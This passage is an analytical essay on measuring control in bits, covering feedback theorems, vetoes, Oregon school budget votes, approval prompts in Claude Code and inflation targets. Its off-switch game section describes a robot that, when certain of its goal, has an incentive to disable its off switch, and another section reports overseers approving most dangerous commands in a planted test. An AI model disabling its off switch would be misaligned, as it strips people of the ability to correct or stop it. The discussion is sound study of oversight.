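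Both results are correct. Touchette and Lloyd measured how predictable the final state becomes, while the password example concerns how many final states a person can choose among. The timer removes a bit of uncertainty without giving anyone a choice. The table compares the two measures in the examples so far. For the store, the uncertainty removed is the amount a user removes by writing a fixed message, such as a million zeros.

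| System | What the controller observes | Bits of uncertainty removed | Bits of choice over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with a button | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp with a button | Whether it is on | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp with a timer | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Store with a password | Nothing | About a billionth | About a billionth |
| Store with a password | The password | 1 million | 1 million |

In the last two rows, 50 bits of observation add about a million bits even to the uncertainty removed. This is consistent with the theorem because Touchette and Lloyd defined ΔH_open as the most uncertainty a blind action could remove from any starting distribution, not just from this particular store. In one such distribution, the password is the one the user was going to type anyway, so she wipes the million bits without having seen it. ΔH_open is therefore a million bits, and the theorem allows someone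 who has seen the password to remove up to 1,000,050.

They described feedback as "essentially a zero sum game", in which each bit of information gathered gives at most one bit of control. This description fits when acting blindly is useless from every starting point, as with the lamp's button. In a world with locks, the theorem still holds but rules out very little.

### The "go" button

Few things in nature work like a password, but people build locks, switches and machines that do. Such devices matter for the 400 gigabit estimate, which assumes that a choice between two options can at best halve the set of possible futures. In the critic's example, a "go" button starts a superintelligent machine that aims to maximise utility as judged by whoever pressed the button. The press carries at most one bit, but there is no limit to what the machine may then do. The machine might also learn what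 the person wants from other sources, and the outcome would then reflect those wishes in far more than one bit of detail.

Whether the premise fails depends on what one counts. Someone who presses the button chooses between a future in which the machine runs and one in which it doesn't, which is one bit of choice. One can also count how unlikely the outcome would have been without the press. Suppose a train has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an unplanned stop in the next minute. A passenger who pulls the emergency cord makes the stop nearly certain, so one pull contributes about 13.3 bits by this second count. It has no upper limit if the machine is powerful enough.

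The usual reply is that a small signal can have a large effect only if the world is already arranged for it, and that reply is right about where the effect comes from. A single switch may open a thousand doors, but whoever wired the doors to it narrowed the possible futures to two, and the person at the switch only picks one. A thief with the password to a rich account can spend only what somebody else put there. Who set up these arrangements is a separate question.

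Counting the bits needed to specify the arrangement, as well as those in the signal, does not restore the one-for-one rule. Suppose the whole world is a string of a billion bits, so naming one position takes 30 bits. A rule for a simple lock names four positions, two to compare and two to swap if the comparison succeeds. Specifying it takes 120 bits, far more than the one bit it protects. But a rule that does the same for a 50-bit password and a million consecutive positions needs only four starting points and two lengths, about 150 bits. Adding the password brings the total to about 200 bits, which is enough to control a million.

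Machinery that does the same thing many times has a short description, and so do the laws of nature. Picking iron out of all the chemical elements takes fewer than seven bits, and iron is the main ingredient of the catalyst that industry uses to make ammonia for fertiliser. Discovering this took many more bits of observation, but people can now use the result without repeating the experiments.

The 400 gigabits still limit how finely people can choose, each second, among the futures that existing arrangements offer them, but not how much those futures differ.

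### Bits against doublings

Bits measure control best when someone has to hold an unstable quantity steady. Suppose an error doubles every period unless someone corrects it, and a controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in an interval one unit wide. After one period, the interval is two units wide. A one-bit message that names the correct half narrows it back to one unit, and the controller can then move the middle of that half onto the target. With less than one bit per period, the interval keeps widening, and no amount of force helps because the controller doesn't know which way to push.

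This is the idea behind the data-rate theorem. If an error grows by a factor λ each period, holding it steady takes at least log₂ λ bits a period, or one bit for each doubling. In general it takes slightly more, because new disturbances keep arriving. Bania obtained a related limit for a single correction. If an error has a bell-curve distribution and the controller can shift it by any amount, each observed bit can at best cut the expected squared error to a quarter, which halves the typical error and so undoes one doubling.

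Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example in which one bit per period is enough to keep an error bounded. The error grows by half each period, and a disturbance then moves it by up to half a unit either way. An observer reports only whether the error is above or below zero, and the controller moves it 1.5 units in the opposite direction. An error between 0 and 2 grows to between 0 and 3, the disturbance widens that range to between −0.5 and 3.5, and the correction brings it to between −2 and 2. The same holds for errors below zero, so an error that starts within 2 units of zero stays within 2 units. Growing by half is 0.58 doublings per period, so one bit is more than the minimum.

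Fewer bits can be enough when the disturbance is very regular. If the error quadruples every period, the theorem calls for 2 bits. But if the only disturbance is always exactly +1 or −1, a single bit indicating which one occurred is enough.

When several quantities drift independently, the bits needed to control them add up. As an idealised example, an election with eight equally likely results provides 3 bits every four years. Those bits could control a single drift that doubles fewer than three times a term, or less than once every 16 months. Three separate drifts that each double every two years double six times a term in total. The range of their possible combinations grows 64-fold each term, and the election result narrows it 8-fold, so the winners know less about the three drifts after each election than after the previous one, however wisely they act.

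In some ways the illustration overstates how much elections can steer. It assumes that voters see the drift exactly, that the result conveys nothing else and that the winners read it correctly. An election with a 95 per cent favourite carries 0.29 bits, enough to keep up only with a drift that takes more than about 14 years to double. But voters can also send signals between elections, and they do not need to correct every drift themselves. An error that dies away on its own needs no bits, and one that a separate mechanism measures and corrects uses none of the voters' 3 bits.

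The data-rate theorem also gives an all-or-nothing answer, and it covers only quantities that would otherwise grow without limit. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) derived a limit that also covers noisy and nonlinear systems. Holding a system in a steady pattern requires information to flow from the system to the controller's actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would initially rise if control stopped.

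Their simplest case is a switch that flips at random. Suppose it flips once a year on average and someone wants to keep it in the right position. Their formula gives the amount of information this takes.

| Share of the time in the right position | Bits needed per year |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 70 per cent | 0.5 |
| 90 per cent | 2.5 |
| 99 per cent | 6.5 |

The switch can't drift off to infinity, so the data-rate theorem gives no useful figure for it. The new limit shows how much information each improvement takes. The controller that reaches 90 per cent with the least information corrects a wrong switch after about six weeks on average. About once in nine years it also flips a right switch to wrong, because never making that mistake would take more information.

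Leighton and colleagues also studied bacteria that swim towards food. Researchers have estimated that a bacterium steers on roughly a hundredth of a bit a second, about a thousandth of what Zheng and Meister found in people. A controller needs more information when the thing it controls becomes unpredictable quickly, and very little when the system spreads slowly.

Even a well-informed controller can fail if its actions have unreliable effects. *Control Capacity* (2017) defines a capacity for this case as the most uncertainty, in bits, that a controller can remove from the state on average. As before, stability requires this capacity to exceed the logarithm of the growth factor.

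### Why old errors matter

Sahai and Mitter proved that Shannon capacity is the wrong measure of whether a channel is good enough for control. A channel may not be good enough even if its capacity exceeds the number of doublings. Shannon had suggested that control problems might teach people more about reliable communication, and Sahai and Mitter found that they do.

Their counterexample keeps the error that grows by half each period, but the observer now sends the exact size of the error instead of a reliable one-bit report. Each message that arrives carries infinitely many bits, so the channel's Shannon capacity is infinite, even though half of the messages get lost at random. When a message arrives, the controller cancels the error completely, and only the latest disturbance remains. When several in a row get lost, the error keeps growing.

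The chance of losing k messages in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, while the squared error is multiplied by 2.25 each period, or by 2.25ᵏ over the run. The product of the two is 1.125ᵏ, which is about 3 for a run of 10 lost messages and about 360 for a run of 50. Long runs are rare, but the squared error grows faster than their probability falls, so the average squared error increases without limit. With the one-bit report, which always arrives, the error never exceeds 2 units.

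The average size of the error, unlike the average of its square, stays bounded over the unreliable channel, because each extra lost message multiplies its contribution by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Whether the channel is good enough therefore depends on how bad large errors are compared with small ones, so no single measure of the channel alone is enough to decide this.

The same channel would be adequate for someone who only wanted to watch. Suppose another controller already holds the quantity steady, and an outsider receives reports over this channel, which loses half of them. When a report goes missing, the outsider can guess that the error is zero. The guess will be somewhat off, but it does no harm, and the next report corrects it. When a controller acts on a bad guess, however, the mistake changes the quantity itself and grows.

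A controller must therefore quickly become more and more certain about the past. Shannon's definition of capacity requires only that errors be rare after a sufficiently long delay. Sahai and Mitter defined a stricter measure, anytime capacity, in which the receiver keeps revising its guesses about everything sent so far. The chance that any guess about something sent more than d periods ago is still wrong must fall at least as fast as 2^(−αd) as d grows, where a larger α means the receiver becomes certain faster. The anytime capacity for a given α is the highest rate, in bits per period, that meets this requirement.

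Their proof that control needs this measure turns any successful controller into a way of sending messages:

1. Take a controller that keeps a growing quantity near its target over some noisy channel, and run it on a simulated quantity. The sender, who can see what the channel delivers, chooses the disturbances so that they spell out a message one bit at a time.
2. The disturbances push the quantity away from the target and the controller pushes it back by nearly the same amount. Anyone who sees the corrections can therefore work out the disturbances, and read the message.
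3. A disturbance from d periods ago, left uncorrected, would by now have grown by λᵈ. If the receiver still had an old bit wrong, the quantity would have to be a very long way from its target.
4. The controller is successful, so this almost never happens, and the older the bit, the less likely it is.

It follows that anyone who can hold the average squared error steady over a channel can also use that channel to send log₂ λ bits a period with α equal to 2 log₂ λ. For an error that grows by half each period, this means 0.58 bits a period with an α of 1.17. The channel that loses half its messages can carry any number of bits, but its α is only 1, because the chance that the last d messages all went missing is 2^(−d). It therefore can't hold the average squared error steady. It can hold the average size of the error steady, which requires an α of only 0.58.

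Sahai and Mitter also proved that a channel with slightly more than the required anytime capacity is enough to stabilize the system, at least when the observer can see what the controller receives. Elections do poorly by this standard because the chances to correct a mistake are so far apart. If the winners misread a result, voters have to wait four years to correct them, and by then a drift that doubles every 16 months has grown eightfold.

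The requirement becomes harder to meet when several drifts share a channel. In the second part of their work, Sahai and Mitter consider two errors, one that grows by about 27 per cent a period and one that grows by about 4 per cent. Together they need 0.39 bits a period. The channel carries one bit at a time and loses 40 per cent of them, so its Shannon capacity is 0.6 bits. The average cube of the error must stay bounded, which is a strict limit on large errors. If the sender puts all the bits in one queue and repeats each until it arrives, every bit has to meet the standard set by the faster-growing error. At that standard the channel carries only about 0.38 bits a period, just short of the 0.39 needed. If the sender gives priority to the bits about the faster-growing error, the same channel can keep both errors within the limit.

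## What a veto controls

A veto is the power to stop a proposal that someone else has written. A president who must sign a bill before it becomes law has one, and so does a patient who must agree to an operation. Each yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less, because people with a veto tend to let most proposals through. How much a veto achieves depends mainly on other things, such as who writes the proposals and what happens after a refusal.

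### What the power to stop is worth

One way to value a veto is to ask when a machine that wanted to help someone would let her switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims only to benefit a particular person but is unsure what she wants. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be negative. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

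If she lets the action go ahead only when it is good for her, waiting gives her U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is Howard's value of information, here the value of learning whether the action is good or bad. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks both are possible, so even a robot that is almost certain its plan is good has a reason to leave the switch alone. A robot that takes its goal for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, because it can't fetch the coffee while it is switched off.

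Suppose each proposal gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses L with probability 0.1, and a person with a veto can always tell which kind it is. She refuses one proposal in ten on average, so each decision carries 0.47 bits, whatever L is. With the veto she gets an average of 9 per proposal. Without it, the choice is between accepting everything, which gives her 9 − 0.1L, and refusing everything, which gives her 0. Accepting everything yields 8 if L is 10 and 4 if L is 50, so the veto is worth 1 per proposal in the first case and 5 in the second.

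If somebody could ban all the proposals, the veto is worth at most 9 per proposal. Once L passes 90, a ban would be better for her than accepting everything, so the veto adds only the value of the good proposals that a ban would throw away. If the proposer would otherwise go ahead regardless, a veto over proposals that lose 1,000 one time in ten saves her 100 per proposal. The same refusals, with the same 0.47 bits, can therefore be worth 9 or 100 depending on what would happen without them.

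Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculated Δ, the robot's incentive to wait, when its beliefs about U follow a bell curve. Δ grows as the curve widens and shrinks as the average moves away from zero. If the average is 0, their formula gives the veto a value of 4.0 when the standard deviation is 10 and 40 when it is 100. In both cases the human refuses half the time, so her decision carries one bit. If the average and standard deviation are both 10, she refuses 16 per cent of the time, so her decision carries 0.63 bits, but the veto is worth only 0.83.

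### When the person makes mistakes

A person who refuses proposals at random adds nothing, because her average result can't be better than the better of always acting and always stopping. If she refuses one proposal in ten without looking, and a bad proposal loses 50, the average result falls from 4 to 3.6. Her decisions still carry 0.47 bits each, the same as those of the person who always gets it right.

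Most people fall somewhere between these extremes. The table shows what the veto is worth if the person misjudges the same fixed share of good and bad proposals. A negative figure means she would do better to accept everything or refuse everything.

| Loss from a bad proposal | Never wrong | Wrong one time in ten | Wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
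| 90 | 9 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 9 | −1.9 | −12.8 |

When the loss from a bad proposal is small, her veto does more harm than good, because she refuses too many good proposals. When the loss is very large, a ban is better than her veto, because she occasionally lets a bad proposal through. Her veto is most useful when the loss is somewhere in between.

Mistakes also raise the raw count, because they make a person's decisions less predictable. Someone who is never wrong produces 0.47 bits per decision, someone who is wrong one time in ten produces 0.68, and someone who is wrong one time in five produces 0.83. But the information their decisions carry about whether the proposal is good falls from 0.47 bits to 0.21 and then to 0.10.

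A fixed error rate underrates people if they take more care when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed they do. In their model, the person with the veto lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value and β measures how erratic she is. If β is 5, she wrongly refuses a gain of 10 about 12 per cent of the time and wrongly accepts a loss of 10 equally often, but she accepts a loss of 50 only about once in 22,000 times. Her veto is then still worth about 7.9 even when a bad proposal loses 1,000. Whether a fallible person should hold a veto over very dangerous proposals therefore depends heavily on whether her errors become rarer as the danger grows.

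A robot that expects a person to make mistakes has to weigh them against its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it, so nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain of U has a reason to wait for a person's decision only if she never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns from what the person communicates about her preferences. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain would defer so readily that it would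 be of little use to her.

The robot makes this calculation with its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it is certain that every proposal gains 10, when in fact one in ten loses 50. It would then expect the veto of a person who is wrong one time in ten to reduce the average gain by 1 per proposal, when her veto actually increases it by 3.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that lacks a fact the person knows may choose something she knows to be disastrous. A veto is most valuable when the proposer is confident and mistaken, but the proposer then sees least reason to respect it.

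### Who proposes and what refusal means

The robot in the off-switch game has the same goal as the person, but most people who write proposals for others to accept or refuse have aims of their own. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a proposer, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget he can get. He offers voters a single figure, which they can only accept or refuse. If a majority refuses, spending goes to a level already set by law, called the reversion point.

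Suppose a single voter wants spending of 50 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If refusing a proposal means spending of 0, she is equally unhappy with 0 and 100, so the superintendent can propose 100 and she will accept it. If refusing means spending of 40, the most she will accept is 60. Each one-unit rise in the spending that follows a refusal, called the reversion point, lowers the approved budget by one unit until the reversion point reaches 50. Above 50, she refuses every increase, and spending stays at the reversion point set by law.

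Anyone who knows what she wants can predict that she will say yes, so her vote carries no bits in either case. Her veto still stops the superintendent from asking for 200. It guarantees her an outcome at least as good as the one after a refusal, but a proposer who knows her well will offer nothing better. If a rival could propose another figure, he could win with anything closer to 50, so competition would push the proposals towards what she wants. She would gain more from the power to propose than from the power to refuse, although she could use either with a single short signal.

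Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse". In the example above, a superintendent with an automatic 40 gets 60, while one who must ask for every dollar gets 100. For the same reason, they doubted proposals in the US Congress in the 1970s to cut spending by making agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years. Few members of Congress would let defence or the courts go to zero, so an agency that controls its own proposals could use the threat of losing all funding to get more.

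They also described a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement voters will approve, whereas in ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a plan so large that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one. Which voter decides the outcome also depends on the condition of the old bridge, so it isn't always the voter in the middle.

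The model is deliberately simple, with one vote, no uncertainty, and a proposer who always wants more. Romer and Rosenthal showed that the last assumption can be relaxed. Suppose the proposer wants 70. If refusal means 0, he proposes 70, although he could get 100. If refusal means 40, he still has to settle for 60. The reversion point then matters only when it prevents him from getting what he wants.

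### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model. Each school district could raise a certain amount of tax without a vote and needed voters' approval to exceed it. The amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. Many districts had a low base or none, so the reversion point varied between districts for reasons that a superintendent in the 1970s couldn't influence. In some districts, failed votes closed the schools for months.

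*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. It estimated that a district needed a reversion of about $211 per student (the amount it could spend if voters rejected its budget) to keep its schools open. Districts just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it, after allowing for differences in income, house values and numbers of children. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The threat of closed schools evidently allowed superintendents to ask for more.

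When the reversion point was above $211, budgets rose by about 0.19 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in it, whereas the simple model predicts that they should fall. A version of the model with random turnout allows either a rise or a fall. The 1971 evidence therefore supports the idea that voters will pay to avoid a disaster more strongly than it supports the exact trade-off between 100 and 60.

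Voters also overestimated the harm of rejecting a budget, so they bargained as if their veto were weaker than it was. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student regardless of the vote, but Ladha and colleagues found that voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Had they counted it, they would have seen that nearly all districts were above the $211 threshold, and the threat of closure would have lost most of its force. The unnoticed aid added roughly 30 per cent to proposed budgets, because superintendents could spend it on top of what voters thought they were approving.

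If a superintendent knew exactly what voters wanted and who would turn out, they would propose the largest budget that could pass and would never lose. Voters rejected 42 of the 111 first proposals, so each result carried 0.96 bits for someone who knew only that rate. In the model, those bits come largely from superintendents' uncertainty about voters' preferences and turnout. Better-informed superintendents would have had fewer budgets rejected, so the results would have carried fewer bits, and voters would have ended up with budgets closer to the most they would tolerate.

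A veto is weaker when the proposal can come back the next month than when the vote is final. Refusals did little to change what superintendents asked for. Of the 42 districts, 25 passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. After the first defeat, 16 districts proposed the same figure again, 3 raised it slightly and 23 cut it, but only 10 cut it by more than 2 per cent. The average proposal in the 42 districts fell from $985 per student to $973. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout rose, and that some opponents changed sides as the closure of the schools approached. They cite a case in Michigan where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, after more women with school-age children had come to vote.

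In May 1987 Oregon changed the reversion point. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*, 55.54 per cent of voters approved a measure that let districts keep levying the amount voters had last approved. People called it the safety net. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reported that 19 districts fell back on it after votes failed in August, and another 18 after votes in September. Education Week (1989) described several earlier cases in which rejected requests had shut down schools.

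Thirty years later, *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) compared budget votes before and after the change. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget kept at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that this "sharply limited" the use of the reversion point as a threat to win approval for large budgets. Voters could still only say yes or no, but they had more influence over the budget because the consequence of a no had changed. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of districts in 1971 because the same districts faced both rules, although other conditions may also have changed.

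How far a proposer exploits his position seems to depend on the size of the district. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 districts in New York in 1975–76 and found that large ones behaved more like the spending maximisers of the model, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a separate study of Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, also found that large districts used low reversion budgets, and the implied threat of closure, to get more money than voters wanted to give.

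### The veto nobody uses

A proposer who expects a refusal may not ask. Suppose a building inspector reads every plan carefully, and the local builders, who know this, submit only sound ones. She approves all 100 plans she receives in a year. In the next town, an inspector approves 100 plans without reading them. Neither inspector refused a plan, so the entropy of each one's decisions is zero, even though the careful inspector may have prevented dozens of unsafe buildings and the careless one prevented none.

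Mutual information between plans and decisions doesn't distinguish the two inspectors either, because it is zero in both towns. In the first town every plan is sound and every decision is yes, so neither varies. In the second the plans vary but the decisions don't. The inspectors differ in what they would do with an unsound plan, and no record of their past approvals contains that.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post about how to tell whether people are losing control to AI systems, proposes sending overseers examples they should flag, to find out who is rubber-stamping decisions. One reader replied that such tests will catch failures that are easy to anticipate but miss others that come from the institution around the overseer. An overseer may recognise a problem and say nothing because she fears legal liability, or her organisation may take too long to act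 on a correct warning.

A planted case also tests only the inspector. Builders submit sound plans because they believe the inspector reads them, and they may believe this about an inspector who stopped reading years ago. Their good behaviour will then last until one of them finds out. To learn whether a veto deters anyone, one has to see how proposals change when the veto appears or disappears, as Oregon's budgets changed with the meaning of a refusal.

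### Approving commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for both routine approvals and a planted case. Claude Code is a program in which an AI model writes and runs software for a user. In its manual mode, it shows the user a command and asks for permission to run it. It can also ask the user to approve a plan for a whole task.

Users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans. Someone who knew only these rates would get, on average, 0.19 bits from each answer to a prompt and 0.96 bits from each answer to a plan. The figure for prompts may be low because nearly all the commands are harmless, as Anthropic thinks most of them are, or because users are clicking through without reading. The high figure for plans doesn't prove that users judge plans well, since rejecting the same share at random would give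 the same figure.

Anthropic then ran the kind of test the inspectors needed. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were approving most of what they saw, whatever it was. Each further approval request added to the raw count of their input, while their chance of stopping a dangerous command fell.

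The result also bears on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A careful person should almost never err on a clearly dangerous command, yet most testers erred. However, they had little reason to care, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A developer working on her own company's database might read more closely.

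Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its own product, an automatic check that was replacing the prompts for most subscribers. The check lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones, and Anthropic reported that it stopped 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The announcement doesn't say how many harmless commands the check or the testers refused in that study. Without those figures nobody can work out how useful either veto is, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The approval rates come from ordinary users and the test results from paid testers, so they don't show that 86 per cent of the dangerous commands in everyday use get through.

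Anthropic's data from real use shows a similar pattern and has similar limits. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a working database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

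Many users had already given up most of their veto. About 62 per cent had at some point turned the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about a whole class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. If a user approves one plan and then answers 50 prompts, her raw count is about 1 bit for the plan and up to 9.7 bits for the prompts. Switching to the automatic check removes nearly all of the 9.7 bits. She can still reject the plan, and she can write rules about what the program must never do, which the check applies to every later command.

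## What a setpoint controls

A setpoint is a value that someone chooses once and that a separate mechanism then tries to reach and hold, like the temperature set on a thermostat. A rule that a program applies to every later command works in much the same way. Unlike someone with a veto, the person who chooses a setpoint can specify the outcome she wants without waiting for a proposal.

Suppose the dial runs from 15 to 22.5 degrees in half-degree steps. It has 16 settings, so if all of them are equally likely, choosing one takes 4 bits. A sensor reads the room's temperature, and a rule starts the furnace when the room is half a degree colder than the setting and stops it when the room is half a degree warmer. All winter the furnace switches on and off in response to wind, sunshine and open doors. A record of the switching would therefore reveal a lot about the weather but little about the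 dial. The setting could be found from a record of the room's temperature, which would reveal almost nothing about the weather.

Ashby, who formulated the law of requisite variety, worked out the general case in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If a regulator cancels every disturbance, whoever sets its target has complete control over the outcome. When the regulator can't cancel them all, the dial has less effect. If the furnace is too weak to heat the room above 18 degrees in January, the nine settings above 18 all leave the room at 18. The resident can choose among only seven temperatures, which is 2.8 bits of control.

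### Amplified regulation

Ashby used a water bath to show how much work a small choice can start. Keeping the bath at a fixed temperature takes 100 corrections a day, or 36,500 a year. Each correction is a choice between heating and cooling, so it takes one bit. Someone could make all the corrections herself, or she could use 1,000 bits to build a thermostat that makes the 36,500 bits of corrections for her. Ashby called this an amplification of about 36 times.

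The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. If nine corrections in ten are in the same direction, each takes 0.47 bits, and the ratio falls to 17. If the thermostat runs for ten years, the original ratio rises to 365. Someone who buys a finished thermostat and turns a 4-bit dial gets about 9,000 bits of correction in a year for each bit she supplies.

This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, because the thermostat gets the information it needs from its own sensor. Ashby compared the thermostat to a crane, whose driver supplies almost none of the energy that lifts the load. That energy comes from coal or oil, and the controls only direct it. Ashby called this supplementation. He thought a crane designer should remember that cranes create no energy, but that someone loading a ship may treat them as amplifiers. In a larger example, 20 men must keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature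 and humidity. They might never manage it by working the controls in each room, but they might by looking after 2,000 air conditioners, because each machine measures the conditions in its own room.

Ashby also applied the law to dictators. Under it, he wrote, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said his control was total. In its strictest form, the raw count includes only what one man could correct by his own responses, and so leaves out the effect of setting targets that thousands of officials work to meet.

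### From a television interview to 2 per cent

An inflation target is a setpoint for an economy. Statisticians measure how fast consumer prices are rising, and if they are rising faster than the target, the central bank raises its interest rate. Borrowing costs more, people and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Choosing a target between 0 and 10 per cent in half-point steps takes 4.4 bits. A bank that meets eight times a year to choose among five possible rate changes sends at most 93 bits in five years. Firms and households make millions of decisions about prices, wages and loans in response. Unlike the air in a room with a thermostat, they can also know the target. If they believe the bank will meet it, they set prices and wages to match, and the bank has less to correct.

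New Zealand adopted the first such target, and popular accounts trace it to a chance remark. Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025) puts it down to "an offhand comment and a political gamble" by the finance minister, Roger Douglas. On 1 April 1988 a television interviewer asked him whether the government was now satisfied with lower inflation. Douglas said no, and gave his aim as around 0, or 0 to 1 per cent. Don Brash, who later became governor of the country's central bank, remembered the remark as entirely off the cuff, as he says in Quartz's *Where did the Fed's 2 percent inflation target come from?*

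In *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation*, Brash writes that inflation had fallen to single figures for almost the first time in 15 years, and that in March Douglas was very concerned that the public would expect the bank to relax and settle for 5 to 7 per cent. Brash presents Douglas's figure as a response to that concern. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's account uses nearly the same words, so the two are not independent. But Marginal Revolution's *How New Zealand invented inflation targeting* (2025), quoting the Works in Progress history, adds that Douglas made similar comments over the following days and asked the bank and the Treasury to develop public goals to support them. This suggests that the remark was more than a slip of the tongue. Douglas probably improvised the figure, but he already wanted to lower the public's inflation expectations.

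The minister told Reuters for *The mouse that roared* (2023), "I just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck," but in 1988 he had said 0 to 1%. The 2% figure came from the Reserve Bank. Official price statistics tend to overstate inflation. Brash and his colleagues estimated the error at about 0.75 percentage points, rounded it up to 1 and added it to the top of the minister's range. Michael Reddell, who headed the monetary policy unit, said that the process "wasn't ruthlessly scientific".

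Economic theory had little to do with it either. McDermott and Williams note that most rich countries at the time announced targets for money or credit. In a speech published by BIS (2000), the bank that serves central banks, a Reserve Bank official traced the design to textbooks on corporate governance, whose advice to state agencies was to set clear objectives and delegate clearly.

Canada followed, then dozens of other countries and the European Central Bank, according to Conversable Economist's *New Zealand the birthplace of inflation targeting* (2025). In New Zealand, 2 per cent was the ceiling of the range, while in Canada it is the centre of a band from 1 to 3 per cent. New Zealand later moved to 1 to 3 per cent too, as Offsetting Behaviour's *In praise of inflation targeting* (2014) notes. The difference is large over time, because 30 years of inflation at 1 per cent raises prices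 by 35 per cent, and 30 years at 2 per cent raises them by 81 per cent.

On 5 November 2026 the Canadian government and its central bank renewed the 2 per cent inflation target for another five years. The Bank of Canada (2026) called low, stable and predictable inflation the best contribution monetary policy can make to people's well-being. If observers had thought a renewal at 2 per cent was 95 per cent likely, news of the renewal carried 0.07 bits. The renewal still set the aim of every rate decision until 2031. A week earlier, the bank had raised its rate to 2.5 per cent after inflation reached 3.1 per cent in September (Lord, 2026, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*).

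The same target can also produce different results under a different rule, so the target alone isn't enough to predict the outcome. Kitco's *Fed's Powell announces policy framework tweaks for changed economic landscape* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the US Federal Reserve kept its 2 per cent goal but dropped a "makeup" strategy it had adopted in 2020. Under such a strategy, a bank that has undershot its target aims above it for a while. Suppose inflation runs at 1 per cent for four years. If the bank makes up the whole shortfall by aiming at 3 per cent for the next four, prices end up 17 per cent higher than at the start, compared with 13 per cent if it simply returns to 2 per cent.

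### Whose number it is

In Canada the elected government and the central bank agree on the inflation target, and the bank alone sets the interest rate. In the United States, Congress wrote the aim in words. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* lists maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. In 2012 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the country's interest rate, defined "stable prices" as 2 per cent inflation. It has no numerical goal for employment, and its chair, Jerome Powell, called such goals "unwise" when he announced the 2025 changes to the statement.

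The 2 per cent inflation target expresses what the public wants only if the number would have been different had the public wanted something else. In New Zealand, Douglas named his figure to change what the public expected, so the information was meant to flow from the minister to the public. Most people dislike inflation, but that doesn't explain why the target should be 2 per cent rather than 1 or 3. The Federal Reserve held ten public events during its 2025 review (Reeve 2025, *The Federal Reserve's 2025 Monetary Policy Framework Review*), but it also stated that the 2 per cent goal "was not a focus of the review" (Federal Reserve 2025), so opinions about the goal had little chance of changing it.

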